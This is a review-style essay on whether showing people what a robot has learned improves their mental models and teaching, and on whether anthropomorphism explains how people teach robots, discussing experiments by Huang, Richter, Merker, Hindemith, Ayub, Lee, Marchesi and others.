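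## Whether showing what the robot has learned corrects the teacher

If a robot's gaze and pauses can mislead its teacher, an obvious remedy is to show her what it has learned. Watching it fail may not be enough, since the people who taught the pacing dogs watched them fail for days and kept rewarding the same steps. The robot could also display its prediction of her next action, indicate where it is uncertain, or show what its program is doing.

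Showing a teacher what the robot has learned might make her mental model of it more accurate, improve her teaching, or make her feel that she understands the robot. Researchers sometimes measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another, but each can occur without the others. A teacher who discovers that her robot can't tell colors apart has a more accurate model of it, but she still can't teach it to sort laundry by color. If a display prompts her to give more demonstrations on the left, she may teach better without knowing why. She may also feel that she understands a robot only because it gives her frequent updates.

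### Predicting the teacher's next move

All three outcomes appear in the experiments in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019). In the first experiment, 87 people taught a virtual learner online to sort objects into three bins. Two rings of objects surrounded the bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring belonged in the bin that matched their shape. Participants gave an example by clicking on an object, which the program then moved to the correct bin. They had to give as few examples as possible while making sure the learner knew both rules.

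The learner considered 1,024 ways of weighing features such as distance and shape, and updated their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each example. It could therefore predict where the teacher would put the next object:

â = argmax Σ p(a | s, θ) b(θ)

Here s is the object the teacher has picked, a is a bin, and θ is one way of weighing the features. b(θ) is the probability the learner currently gives θ, and p(a | s, θ) is the probability that a teacher who weighs the features that way would choose bin a. The sum runs over every θ, and "argmax" picks the bin with the highest total. Suppose the learner gives "nearest bin" a probability of 70% and "same shape" 30%. If the two rules send an object to different bins, the learner will predict the nearest bin, with about 70% confidence.

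Each person taught two lessons. In the first, the learner did not show its predictions. In the second, as soon as the teacher picked an object, the learner moved toward the bin it predicted and announced its guess, then acknowledged whether the guess had been wrong.

Huang and colleagues also varied the learner. One version began with equal probabilities. Another had a biased prior, so it started out strongly expecting objects to go in the nearest bin. A third could not represent shape, so it could never learn the rule for the outer ring.

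To measure how accurate the teacher's mental model was, Huang and colleagues asked her how well the learner had learned each rule, converted her answer to a number from 0 to 1, and subtracted the learner's actual performance on that rule. They call the result the mental model discrepancy. If her answer converts to 0.8 and the learner gives the correct bins an average probability of 0.4, the discrepancy is +0.4, which means she has overestimated the learner. A negative discrepancy means she has underestimated the learner.

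| Learner | Teacher's estimate, with feedback | Examples given, with feedback | Learner's final performance, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | More accurate for both rules | No significant change | No significant change |
| Biased prior | No significant change | No significant change | Better |
| No shape feature | More accurate for the outer ring | More | Worse |

With the biased learner, teachers who saw its predictions gave a larger share of their examples from the outer ring, where it needed them. Their final estimates didn't become significantly more accurate, perhaps because they hadn't been far off to begin with. The learner that started from equal probabilities was doing well, but teachers had underestimated it. Seeing its predictions corrected their estimates, but there was little left to improve in their teaching.

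Everyone saw the feedback only in the second lesson, so practice may explain part of these changes. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who saw the feedback first could have used what they learned from it in the lesson without feedback. Practice alone wouldn't explain why performance improved with one learner and got worse with another.

### Teaching a rule that the robot can't learn

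Teachers who saw feedback from the learner that couldn't represent shape ended up with a more accurate estimate of how badly it knew the outer-ring rule. But they gave it more examples than teachers without feedback, and it performed worse. Feedback should have been most useful with this learner, because a teacher who recognizes a hopeless lesson can stop. Huang and colleagues explain that the teachers persisted with the rule until they finally realized it was impossible to teach.

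This persistence is easier to understand from the teacher's side. She can tell from a wrong prediction that the learner hasn't learned the rule, but not whether it needs more examples or lacks the feature. Suppose she thinks an ordinary learner is ten times as likely as one that lacks the shape feature. She expects the ordinary learner to be wrong about half the time at this stage, and the one without shape to guess among three bins and be wrong two thirds of the time. Each mistake then multiplies the odds in favor of the ordinary learner by 1/2 ÷ 2/3, or 0.75. After eight straight mistakes, the odds have fallen from 10 to about 1, so she still has no reason to prefer either explanation. One lucky guess would multiply the odds by 1.5 and offset more than one mistake.

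The figure of ten comes from simulated teachers that Huang and colleagues built to predict how feedback would help. The more sophisticated one started with a list of possible learners, including some that lacked a feature, and assigned the ordinary learner ten times the probability of each of the others. It quickly identified its learner. A person's list may not include a learner that can't perceive shape, in which case no number of mistakes will lead her to conclude that she is teaching one.

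Huang and colleagues don't say why the extra examples made performance worse. One likely reason is that a learner that lacks the shape feature has to explain the outer-ring examples using its other features. If it sees many objects go into a distant bin, it may give distance less weight and get worse at the inner ring too. The feedback made the teaching more harmful to this learner, even though it made the teacher's estimate more accurate.

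### A glance that half the teachers understood

In a second experiment, 17 students taught the same task to a PR2, a large two-armed robot. The robot began with the biased prior. In the second lesson it turned its head toward the bin where it expected the object to go, but nobody had told the students what this meant. Nine worked out that the gaze was related to the robot's idea of the rule. The other eight thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding.

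The nine who understood the gaze gave more examples from the outer ring, and their robot learned better. Their estimates became more accurate only for the inner ring. None of this happened with the other eight, who misread the gaze. Yet they also said that the gaze made it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching.

Some of that feeling may have come from practice, since the lesson with gaze was again the second one. With eight people, the lack of a significant improvement is also weak evidence that nothing improved. Still, a designer who had only asked these students whether the gaze was helpful would have heard that it was.

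Showing the learner's confidence made less difference than showing its predictions. In the online experiment, some learners moved faster when they were more certain, but their teachers did no better than those whose learner always moved at the same speed. With the PR2, almost nobody noticed that its head sometimes turned more slowly.

### A score for the mismatch

Huang and colleagues measured the mismatch after the lesson, but Richter and colleagues wanted to measure it during the lesson and show the teacher the result. Their 150 online participants taught a virtual robot a puzzle like sudoku, in which tokens of three shapes, three colors and three sizes have to fill a grid so that no shape, color or size repeats in a row or column. In each of up to 25 rounds, a participant placed three tokens and described in ten words or fewer what she meant to teach. The robot learned only from the tokens.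 Three blue tokens taught it "blue", and three tokens of different colors taught it that colors must be unique.

A language model matched the typed intention to a list of concepts the robot could learn. A separate program, which participants knew as the supervisor, then calculated a mismatch score:

S = 1 − [ Σ M(cᵢ, K) × Learned(cᵢ) ] / N

K stands for the key terms in the teacher's sentence. M(cᵢ, K) is 1 if she meant to teach concept cᵢ and 0 if not. Learned(cᵢ) is 1 if the robot learned it and 0 if not, and N is the number of concepts the robot learned in that round. If the robot learned nothing, the score is 1, the worst possible.

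Suppose a teacher types "different shapes and colors" and puts down a large blue circle, a medium red circle and a medium yellow square. She intended two concepts, but the robot learned only one, "unique colors", because the objects have three colors but only two shapes. The sum is 1 and N is 1, so the formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match. But Richter and colleagues give this case as an example of partial alignment and score it 0.5, which is the result if you divide by the number of concepts the teacher intended.

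| What happened | Score if divided by concepts learned | Score if divided by concepts intended |
|---|---|---|
| She intended two concepts, and the robot learned one of them | 0 | 0.5 |
| She intended one concept, and the robot learned it and another | 0.5 | 0 |

A teacher is penalized for accidental lessons if her score is divided by the number of concepts the robot learned, and for failed lessons if it is divided by the number she intended to teach. The two versions would lead to different advice, and it is uncertain which one participants' feedback followed.

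Either way, the score compares what the teacher wanted with what the robot learned, which is only indirect evidence of what she believes. A careful teacher might put down three tokens that are neither all alike nor all different in color, shape or size, to check that the robot learns nothing from them. She would get the worst score even though she was right about the robot. The supervisor's feedback also relied on a running average over all rounds. After nine failures, a perfect tenth round would lower the average only to 0.9, so a teacher who had just understood the robot would still look badly mistaken.

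### Better scores without a better explanation

One group of 50 got feedback based on the mismatch score. Another group heard only whether the robot had learned anything in the last round, and a third got no feedback from the supervisor. In all three groups, the robot filled in the grid after every fifth round to show what it had learned.

| Feedback | Average teaching score, out of 13 | Agreement with "I have a correct mental model" of how it learns, out of 5 |
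|---|---|---|
| Based on the mismatch score | 10.52 | 2.06 |
| Whether the robot had learned anything | 9.54 | 2.24 |
| None | 8.88 | 2.28 |

The teaching scores measure how much the robot learned, not how large the mismatch was. The group with mismatch feedback clearly did better than the group without feedback, but its advantage over the group told only whether the robot had learned is much less certain. Richter and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the direction they had predicted, and the result (t = 1.66) is almost exactly at the 5% threshold. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

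People with mismatch feedback also didn't feel they understood the robot any better. On average, they rated their understanding slightly lower than the other two groups did, and all three groups were well below the middle of the scale. The mismatch group rated the feedback as slightly less helpful than the group with the simpler feedback did.

Richter and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the feedback improved teachers' understanding, because the robots in that group learned faster. This is possible, since people can know how to do things they can't explain. But Richter and colleagues also suggest a simpler mechanism. Someone who means to teach "large" and accidentally teaches "small" gets praise with the simple feedback and may repeat what she did. With the mismatch feedback, she gets no praise, so she is less likely to stick with a bad strategy. That could improve her teaching even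 if she never discovers how the robot learns.

After positive feedback, 54% of participants in the mismatch group taught the robot something in the next round, compared with 47% in the group with the simpler feedback. Richter and colleagues take this as further support, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Positive feedback in the mismatch group went only to people who had just taught what they meant to teach, while in the other group it also went to people who had been lucky and would probably do worse in the next round whatever feedback they got.

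Richter and colleagues could have collected better evidence. All three groups typed their intentions, so the researchers could have compared how far the mismatch itself fell in each. They could also have shown participants three new tokens at the end and asked what the robot would learn from them. Without such a test, the experiment supports the claim that the feedback improved teaching, but it barely supports the claim that the feedback corrected the teacher's mental model.

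### An explanation, a preview or a plain request

A robot could also tell its teacher what her lesson left unclear. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She always keeps the cup upright, but its distance from a laptop varies. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was just concentrating on the cup.

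Their model of the demonstrations shows why:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

τ is the path of the cup, φᵢ(τ) is the path's score on feature i, such as distance from the laptop, and θᵢ is how much the teacher cares about that feature. βᵢ is how consistently she attends to it while demonstrating. If she forgets the laptop, its β is 0, and the product is 0 however much she cares. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help. The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot from one demonstration to the next and asks about those.

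In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. They knew all four goals: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people. Before they demonstrated, the robot made a plain request, previewed the path it would take, or said which feature it was uncertain about. Everyone experienced all three. Merker and colleagues chose the feature in advance, so the explanation was always correct.

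Merker and colleagues scored what the robot had learned on a scale based on the range from the worst available path to the best. The score rose by an average of 0.021 after the explanation, but fell by 0.016 after the preview and 0.018 after the plain request. This difference may be partly due to how the program interpreted the demonstrations. After an explanation, it assumed that the new demonstrations were mainly about the feature it had named and gave them more weight for that feature. After a preview or a plain request, it weighted all demonstrations equally.

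When Merker and colleagues applied the special weighting in all three cases, the differences were no longer significant, though the explanation still did slightly better. Without the weighting, the score fell after the explanation too, by 0.017. So most of the measured benefit came from how the robot interpreted its teacher, and isn't evidence that the teacher demonstrated much better. The weighting is still useful, because a robot that has asked about the laptop has good reason to assume the next demonstration is about the laptop.

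The explanation changed what people paid attention to. After hearing it, they overwhelmingly reported emphasizing the right feature, whereas after a preview they often picked the wrong one. They also became less consistent about the features the robot hadn't mentioned.

But the explanation created a new misunderstanding. When the robot said it was uncertain about the laptop, some people moved the mug as far from the laptop as they could. Others showed the robot a safe working distance, and so passed closer to the laptop than they had without the explanation. As a result, the average distance hardly changed, but the distances varied more. In the simulations before the user study, the artificial teachers could interpret such a request in only one way, and asking about the right feature helped much more reliably.

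Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred the preview and two preferred the plain request. Those who liked the preview said it gave them a concrete path to correct. But their preference is a poor guide to what the preview taught them, because people often misidentified the problem after seeing it.

### Teaching people how the robot is built

A teacher may misread a display because she doesn't know how the robot works. Hindemith and colleagues tested whether a short technical introduction would help. Their robot learned the names of objects by storing a spoken word with a printed marker on the object, much as a shop scanner uses a barcode. It understood only fixed phrases and followed a fixed sequence of steps.

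The 122 participants watched a successful lesson and then three that failed. In one, the person turned the marker away from the camera. In another, she said "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup". In the third, she named the object before showing it. Participants had to explain what had gone wrong.

Some teachers first watched a video about the robot's components and their limits. The video avoided human comparisons, so it said that a microphone processes speech, not that the robot hears. Others saw a live display during each lesson, with the camera image, a transcript that turned red when the robot couldn't interpret a sentence, and an icon for the current step. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

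Across the three failures, people who had both the video and the display gave significantly more correct explanations than any other group. The video alone helped people explain the hidden marker but not the other two errors, which the display alone seemed, if anything, to make harder to explain. A red sentence on the display shows that something went wrong with the words, but a viewer who doesn't know about the fixed phrases may well blame the microphone. The video describes the fixed phrases but can't show which sentence broke the rule.

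This is some of the clearest evidence that information can make people's mental models of a robot more accurate, because participants had to explain specific failures and not just rate their own understanding. A person who can explain why a robot rejected "It is a cup" will presumably rephrase the sentence, but participants only watched someone else teach, so the study provides little evidence about teaching itself. The robots' rules were also unusually simple. If a program learns from thousands of images, it would be harder to explain in a short video what it learns from one more.

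### Choosing what to show

People in Hindemith and colleagues' study often recognized the wrong phrase or the wrong order by comparing the failure with the successful lesson they had seen first. Comparison is also central to the advice in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, where Booth, Sharma and colleagues review 35 works on human-robot teaching using two theories of how people learn concepts. According to one, analogical transfer theory, people make sense of something new by matching its structure to something familiar. They find this easier if the two cases are side by side and lined up so that the differences stand out.

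Variation theory is more specific about the order of examples. The learner, here the human teacher, first sees the same thing repeated. Then one aspect changes while everything else stays the same (contrast). Next, that aspect stays the same while the others change (generalization). Finally, everything varies, as in ordinary life (fusion).

Contrasting examples could have helped the teachers whose learner couldn't represent shape. They picked objects freely, so shape and position usually changed together, and a wrong prediction could have many causes. If a teacher could swap a round object for a square one in the same place and the prediction stayed the same, she would have good reason to suspect that the learner was ignoring shape. A learner with the biased prior might also fail this test at first, so she would have to repeat it after a few examples that depend on shape. This could still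 be much quicker than waiting for eight mistakes.

The theory also suggests why Merker and colleagues' preview was hard to interpret. A single path reflects how the robot treats the laptop, the person, the table and the cup all at once. Showing two paths that differed only in how much the laptop influenced them might have made the problem obvious.

Booth and colleagues offer design advice drawn from research on mathematics, chemistry and language lessons, and their review includes no new experiment with robots. In Zewe (2022), *How to help humans understand robots*, Booth says that studies rarely show people a robot's mistakes, although people need negative examples to learn what a robot is not. The next step was to rebuild some of the reviewed experiments and see whether the theories help. This matters because a sequence of repetitions and contrasts takes time, and a teacher who wants her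 kitchen tidied may not be willing to study her robot first.

### More than one session

A teacher with her own robot would have weeks to correct her mental model of it, even without a course. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2023) had 60 students each teach a robot arm 25 household objects over five sessions, usually several days apart. The students typed an object's name on a tablet, saved as many images of it as they liked, and then tested whether the robot could find it. The tablet showed what the robot's camera had detected.

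The robot used one of three programs. The first trained only on the latest session's objects and tended to forget earlier ones. The second stored a compact summary of each object to avoid this, and the third kept all the images and retrained on them every session. With the first program, the robot found about half the objects in the first session, 30% in the second and about 25% after that. Its teachers' ratings of its competence, usability and trustworthiness fell significantly over the sessions.

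Participants had clearly noticed that the robot was doing badly, but they may not have known why. A robot that forgets and a robot with poor eyesight both fail to find the cup, but only the first would benefit from seeing last week's objects again. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (Ayub, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) examined how people taught in 200 sessions with the forgetful program and the one that stored summaries. People who had the forgetful robot didn't reteach objects it had got wrong significantly more often than the others did. For participants as a whole, the number of images per object, the number of teaching phases and the amount of reteaching didn't change significantly from the first session to the last.

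Five sessions seem to have changed people's opinion of the robot more than how they taught it, though the measures are coarse. For example, someone could save the same number of images but choose much better angles. People who had programmed robots before gave a different number of images than the others, but their robots were no more accurate.

Some habits also made the robot's forgetting harder to notice. In later sessions, many people with the forgetful robot tested it more on new objects than on old ones, so they saw less of the forgetting. They may have given up on the old objects or just been more interested in the new ones. Others called every cup and mug "cup", which gave the robot fresh examples of cups in several sessions and helped it remember them. This was effective teaching, but they may have chosen the name only because it was shorter.

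Neither study tested what participants believed about the robot's learning, and neither did *Train your robot in AR* (Belardinelli, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers left augmented-reality glasses in an office lobby for about 13 weeks so that coworkers could teach a holographic robot whenever they liked. People showed it how to heat milk or toast bread. The robot labeled the objects and actions it recognized, stated what it had learned, and asked questions such as whether the microwave could also heat cola. When someone gave it a task, a transparent copy of the robot acted out its plan.

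This robot showed far more about its learning than most, and after one session people on average felt they understood it moderately well. Of the 33 people in the analysis, 16 came back for a second session, and only two used it three times or more. Among those who returned, the feeling of understanding fell slightly, but not significantly. They may have learned nothing new about the robot, or discovered that it was more complicated than they had thought. A teacher who is correcting a false belief could easily feel less sure of herself for a while, so we can't tell which happened from a questionnaire about how well people felt they understood the robot.

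## Whether anthropomorphism explains how people teach robots

People who teach robots scold them, slow down for them and wait for their eyes to catch up. This behavior may seem to show that people think robots have minds that can infer what a teacher intends. This conclusion rests on the premises that people teach robots in ways they also use with children or pets, and that those ways of teaching presuppose a learner with such a mind.

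This matters to anyone who wants to improve people's teaching. If a person teaches badly because she has a false belief about the robot's mind, correcting that belief should help. But if she scolds the robot out of habit, she may have no false belief to correct.

### The steps of the argument

The first premise is only partly true. Adults spoke with intense emotion to a toy dinosaur, but they pointed and smiled less for a computer than for a toddler. The evidence about pets is weaker. People used reward and punishment buttons in much the same way for an arrow as for a dog, so we can infer little from their method about what kind of creature they had in mind.

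The second premise is true of some methods more than others. A teacher who holds a cup closer to a robot's camera only has to believe that the robot can see. When praise is used as a message, the learner has to do more, because it must work out what the teacher approved of. But Ho and colleagues' action-signaling learner does this with Bayes' rule and a list of possible policies. A teacher who pictures a learner like that believes it can infer what she wants, and she may be right. She doesn't have to believe it has feelings or thinks as people do.

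"Presuppose" is also ambiguous. A method may work only on a learner with a certain ability, but a person can use it without believing that the learner has that ability. For example, a person who thanks a cash machine uses words that make sense only if someone is listening, but she probably doesn't think the machine heard her. So even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Another problem is that people sometimes use the word "anthropomorphism" for the behavior it is supposed to explain. If talking to a robot as one talks to a child counts as anthropomorphism, anthropomorphism can't be the reason people do it. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) discusses a definition that avoids this by separating the attribution of human qualities from its causes and effects. Under that definition, a humanlike face is a possible cause of anthropomorphism,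 and talking to the robot as if it were a child is a possible effect.

### Five explanations

In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that three factors affect whether people anthropomorphize something. People are more likely to do so if their knowledge of humans comes to mind easily and seems to apply to it, if they want to understand and predict what it does, and if they lack company. The second factor could be strong in teaching, because a teacher has to anticipate what the robot will do without seeing its program.

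According to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, traits such as eyes or a voice can be enough to make people think of a human. In the same article, Epley says that thinking about objects activated the same parts of the brain as thinking about other people's minds, which he takes as a sign that seeing a mind in a machine may be more than a metaphor.

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argue that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, without considering whether the rules fit. In one of their experiments, a computer with a male or female voice taught people facts. People later thought the male-voiced computer knew more about technology than about romance, and the female-voiced one knew more about romance. Presumably none of them would have defended the idea that a computer has a gender. Nass and Moon conclude that anthropomorphism can't explain their results.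 If they are right, people may praise a robot that takes turns and answers in a friendly voice even if they have no particular belief about its mind.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what something will do. A chemist who predicts a reaction from the laws of physics takes the physical stance. A driver who expects the car to slow when she presses the brake takes the design stance, because she relies on what the car's makers built it to do. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) point out that people can do this with a robot without thinking that it really has beliefs or desires.

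The intentional stance would have helped the people whose dogs paced back and forth for praise, because a rational dog that wants praise will go back for more. Those teachers may have assumed that the dog wanted to do the right thing, which is also an intentional explanation but the wrong one. If so, they misjudged what the dog wanted, and it would have been more useful to tell them that it acted as if it wanted treats than to tell them that it had no mind.

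Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, propose that people treat a social robot much as they treat a puppet, talking to the character it depicts while knowing that the robot is a machine.

The last possibility is that people teach robots out of a general habit of communication. People learn to teach by teaching other people, who usually try to understand them, and may teach the same way with anything that appears to learn. The similar results for a cartoon dog and a four-year-old fit this explanation, as do the results for the arrow.

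Most of these accounts are about how people treat machines in general. The table extends them to teaching.

| Explanation | The robot looks more human | The teacher hears that it comes from another place | The teacher finds out how it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-factor theory | She teaches it more as she would a person | She credits it with what people from there know | She relies less on her knowledge of people |
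| Mindless social habit | More social cues bring out more social behavior | It matters if it brings a stereotype to mind | Little changes while the cues stay the same |
| Intentional stance | It matters if it changes what she thinks the robot wants or knows | It matters for the same reason | She takes the design stance if that predicts better |
| Depiction | She imagines a different character | She imagines a different character or different makers | She may still play along with the character |
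| General communicative habit | Little changes | Little changes | Little changes |

The last column is the most useful for separating the explanations, but the hardest to fill with evidence. The people who taught reward-maximizing learners didn't change their praise, but nobody had told them how these learners worked. Pupils who taught a Pepper robot switched from long explanations to short phrases when it failed to understand them. That counts against a completely fixed habit, though they might have done the same with a person who spoke little Swedish.

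### Playing along with a character

Clark and Fischer want to explain why people greet robots, feel sorry for them and chat with them while knowing that they are machines. They compare this to looking at Michelangelo's *David*. A visitor can see a block of marble, a statue of a man, or David about to face Goliath, and knows that these are different things. Similarly, a person looking at the humanoid robot Asimo can see the machinery, the parts of it that represent a body, or a character called Asimo who likes to kick a ball. Unlike David, a robot's character shares the person's time and place, so the two can do real things together, such as play football.

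Clark and Fischer support this with an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, in which 90 people aged 9 to 15 spent a quarter of an hour with a robot called Robovie. Afterward, 60% said that Robovie had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it, so at least 49% said both. These answers seem contradictory unless they were thinking of the character when they answered the first question and of the machine when they answered the second.

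Owners of the robot dog AIBO also seem to have kept both in mind. On an online forum, they wrote about its moods and their affection for it, but 75% of their posts included words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer".

Not everyone responds to a robot socially. When AIBO greeted people who had to direct it along a route, some returned the greeting and one just told it to go straight. Those who responded socially were more likely to use full sentences and to call the robot "he" or "she". Similarly, about half the users of a robot receptionist in a university building began by greeting it, and they were also more polite and more likely to make small talk. The way people instruct a robot may therefore depend partly on whether they feel like interacting with it socially.

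Clark and Fischer don't apply their account to training a robot, but it suggests a different source of mental model mismatch. A teacher who says "good dog" to AIBO speaks to the character, but the program does the learning. She may know that there is a program and still not know how her words affect it. AIBO's owners understood one connection between the machine and the character, because they knew that the dog would stop moving when the battery ran out. The connection between praise and the program is much harder to discover. Under this account, a teacher who already knows that AIBO is a machine still needs to be told what the machine does with the word "good".

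### Objections to the depiction account

In a reply published alongside Clark and Fischer's article, Bigman, Surdel and Ferguson argue that a separate theory of depiction is unnecessary because people attribute traits to robots by the same mental processes they use with humans. They note that people differ in their willingness to treat a robot as a person, just as they differ in how much humanity they see in strangers and pets. People's attitudes to a robot also change from one moment to the next, as their impressions of other people do during a conversation. Bigman and colleagues admit that their account may not explain why people sometimes seem to suspend their disbelief on purpose.

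In *On depicting social agents* (2023), their answer to the replies, Clark and Fischer object to how researchers measure such traits. In one study, people rated how far various gadgets, including a hugging pillow called Pillow Mate, had free will or a mind of their own. Clark and Fischer think these people could only have meant their ratings as metaphors, and would have said no if asked whether the pillow literally had free will. On this point they cite a 2022 review of mental state attribution by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke.

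Asking people whether they mean it literally may not settle the matter either, because they may not be able to report accurately how they think about a robot (Rueben, 2023, *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*). A teacher may say that her robot has no mind and still expect it to know why she is annoyed. Her predictions of what the robot will do next would be better evidence of how she thinks about it than her answer to a question about minds.

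Several commentators insist that people treat social robots as real social agents. Clark and Fischer reply to one such group that an object people "see as" a real agent can't itself be one. This may be correct about robots, but it doesn't show what people believe about them, since a person can sincerely mistake a depiction for the real thing. Malle and Zhao (2023), in *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, separate the claim about what robots are from the claim about how people think of them. Only the claim about how people think of robots is relevant to teaching.

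Bartneck argues that the theory can't be tested properly because it has too many concepts and doesn't define well enough how they relate. This is a serious weakness in explaining how people teach, because opposite behaviors both fit the theory: a teacher who speaks warmly to the robot is engaging with the character, and one who speaks curtly has chosen not to. The theory would have to predict which teachers will engage and when they will stop.

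### What people think a robot from Hong Kong knows

Changing a robot's described origin while keeping its body the same is a good way to find out whether people have specific beliefs about it. *Human Mental Models of Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Lau, Kiesler et al., 2005) used this method with students in Hong Kong to compare two explanations of people's social behavior toward machines. If people respond mindlessly to social cues, they don't need a theory of how the robot works. If they have a mental model of the robot, their behavior should depend on what they think this particular robot knows about the task.

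The students watched a video of a robot talking to an experimenter. Half heard it speak Cantonese and learned that a Hong Kong university had built it. The other half heard it speak English and learned that a university in New York had built it. All of them then looked at photographs of 14 landmarks and estimated how likely the robot was to recognize each one. These are the average estimates from the second experiment, which had 48 participants:

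| Who would know the landmark | Robot from New York | Robot from Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| People in both cities | 89% | 89% |
| Only people in Hong Kong | 77% | 88% |
| Only people in New York | 68% | 69% |
| People in neither city | 49% | 56% |

The students expected both robots to know the landmarks that people know. There is no obvious technical reason for a robot to recognize a famous building more easily than an obscure one, except that its makers may have had more pictures of the famous one. The robot's origin also mattered, mostly because students thought the New York robot was less likely to know landmarks that only people in Hong Kong would know, though they didn't think it was more likely to know those that only New Yorkers would know.

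The first experiment had the same pattern but is less reliable. The paper reports 60 participants, while its statistical tests are what one would expect from 30. The students in that experiment also thought the Hong Kong robot understood speech better, so they may have given it higher estimates because it seemed more advanced. In the second experiment, the students rated the two robots' speech and communication about equally.

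Lee and colleagues conclude that designers should consider the information people use to form a mental model of a robot, as well as the social cues it gives. This is sensible advice, but the experiment doesn't rule out mindless habit as an explanation. The robot's language is a social cue, and it changed along with the robot's origin. Someone who hears Cantonese and thinks of Hong Kong may be applying a stereotype, just as Nass and Moon's participants did when they heard a male voice.

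Anthropomorphism isn't needed to explain these results either. A student might reason that engineers in Hong Kong would naturally load their robot with pictures of Hong Kong. This reasoning, called the design stance, leads to similar estimates as thinking of the robot as a local person. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could describe to students a robot built in New York but trained on pictures of Hong Kong. Students should expect it to know Hong Kong if they think about its data, but not if they think of it as a New Yorker.

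Beliefs like these could easily affect how people teach a robot. In earlier work on communication between people, Lee and Chiu found that students spent less time describing a landmark if they thought the other person already knew it. A teacher might similarly leave out directions if a robot's local accent suggested that it knew the area. But Lee and colleagues measured only what people thought the robot knew, so their results don't show whether anyone would teach it differently.

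### Whether a humanlike appearance changes the teaching

According to *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, there is evidence that people attribute more mental capacities to robots that look more human. The relationship may not be linear, so a robot with a slightly more human face may not always seem to have slightly more of a mind.

The effect may also depend on the observer. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played a game for real money with a person or a computer agent. Participants cooperated as much with an agent that looked like a person as with a real person, but much less with one that looked like a dog, unless they owned a dog. The difference between dog owners and others is hard to explain as a uniform response to a dog's face. It fits the three-factor theory better, assuming that knowledge of dogs can come to mind in the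 same way as knowledge of people.

The nearest thing to evidence that attribution changes teaching comes from Killingsworth, Saylor and Levin, who found that how people divided up a filmed action for an audience was linked to how far they thought that audience could have intentions. The anthropomorphic explanation predicts this link, and a general habit would not produce it. But dividing up a film for an imagined audience is only a small part of teaching, and people who taught by pressing buttons hardly distinguished between a robot, a dog and an arrow. Perhaps attribution affects how people explain an action but has little effect on how they grade one.

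### Curious or badly calibrated?

Marchesi and colleagues tested how readily people explain a robot's behavior by its mental states. They made 34 three-photograph stories about iCub, a humanoid robot. Each story had a slider below it with a sentence at each end. One sentence gave a mechanical explanation of iCub's behavior, such as its calibration or a malfunction, and the other gave a mental explanation, such as curiosity or a desire. The researchers scored the answers from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental).

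The 106 Italian-speaking participants scored 40.73 on average, so they leaned slightly toward the mechanical explanations. The robot and its facial expression were the same in every story, but the average score for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78. People's explanations therefore depended heavily on what the robot seemed to be doing.

Of the 89 participants who had no familiarity with robots, 62 gave mostly mechanical answers and 27 gave mostly mental ones. For each story, they tended to choose one explanation or the other rather than the middle of the scale. Familiarity with robots made no significant difference, but only 17 participants had any.

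The differences between the stories are more informative than the average score. Marchesi and colleagues stress that the average was significantly above zero, but this shows very little, because a group could score zero only if everyone pushed the slider all the way to the mechanical end for every story. The differences suggest that people pick whichever explanation suits the scene, as we would expect from Dennett's account.

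Participants also had to choose between two sentences that the researchers had written. Someone who thought iCub was following a program to greet visitors might find neither "curious" nor "badly calibrated" right, and pick the less awkward one. Marchesi and colleagues checked the sentences with 14 people who had degrees in philosophy and rewrote 15 of the pairs, mostly because the mechanical sentences didn't sound mechanical enough. They didn't compare iCub with a human or with a robot that doesn't look human. When the researchers tried the questionnaire with pictures of a person, participants found the task very strange.

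They also describe an earlier experiment in which people explained the behavior of a humanoid robot and a person in very similar ways. For example, participants might read that "Ellis", who was either a robot or a person, had burned a cake, and then explain why. They were less confident about their explanations when Ellis was a robot. We would expect this if people find it convenient to describe a robot in terms of mental states but aren't sure that it has any.

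If belief in a robot's mind explains how people teach it, people who prefer mental explanations of its behavior should use praise as a message, and point, more often than other people do. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) presents a revised questionnaire that measures how people differ in this preference. Researchers could give it to teachers before a lesson and see whether their scores predict how they teach.

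### Whether the experiments produce the behavior

Researchers often give people a learner that looks or acts like a child or pet, then report that people treat it like one. Thomaz told participants that Sophie had a mind of its own. Ho and colleagues had participants move a slider between an electric shock and delicious treats, which makes sense only if the learner can feel pain or enjoy food. Vollmer and colleagues timed one robot's random gaze to match recordings of small children. These studies don't show that people would think of a robot in the same way without these cues.

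Studies of attribution have the same weakness. Clark and Fischer discuss one in which people rated the mental capacities of a robot called Kismet after reading a short description. The description called the robot "he" and explained how Kismet observes social signals and responds with signals of "his own". Unsurprisingly, people thought Kismet had some capacity to act and decide. They might have given different ratings if the description had covered only the motors and cameras.

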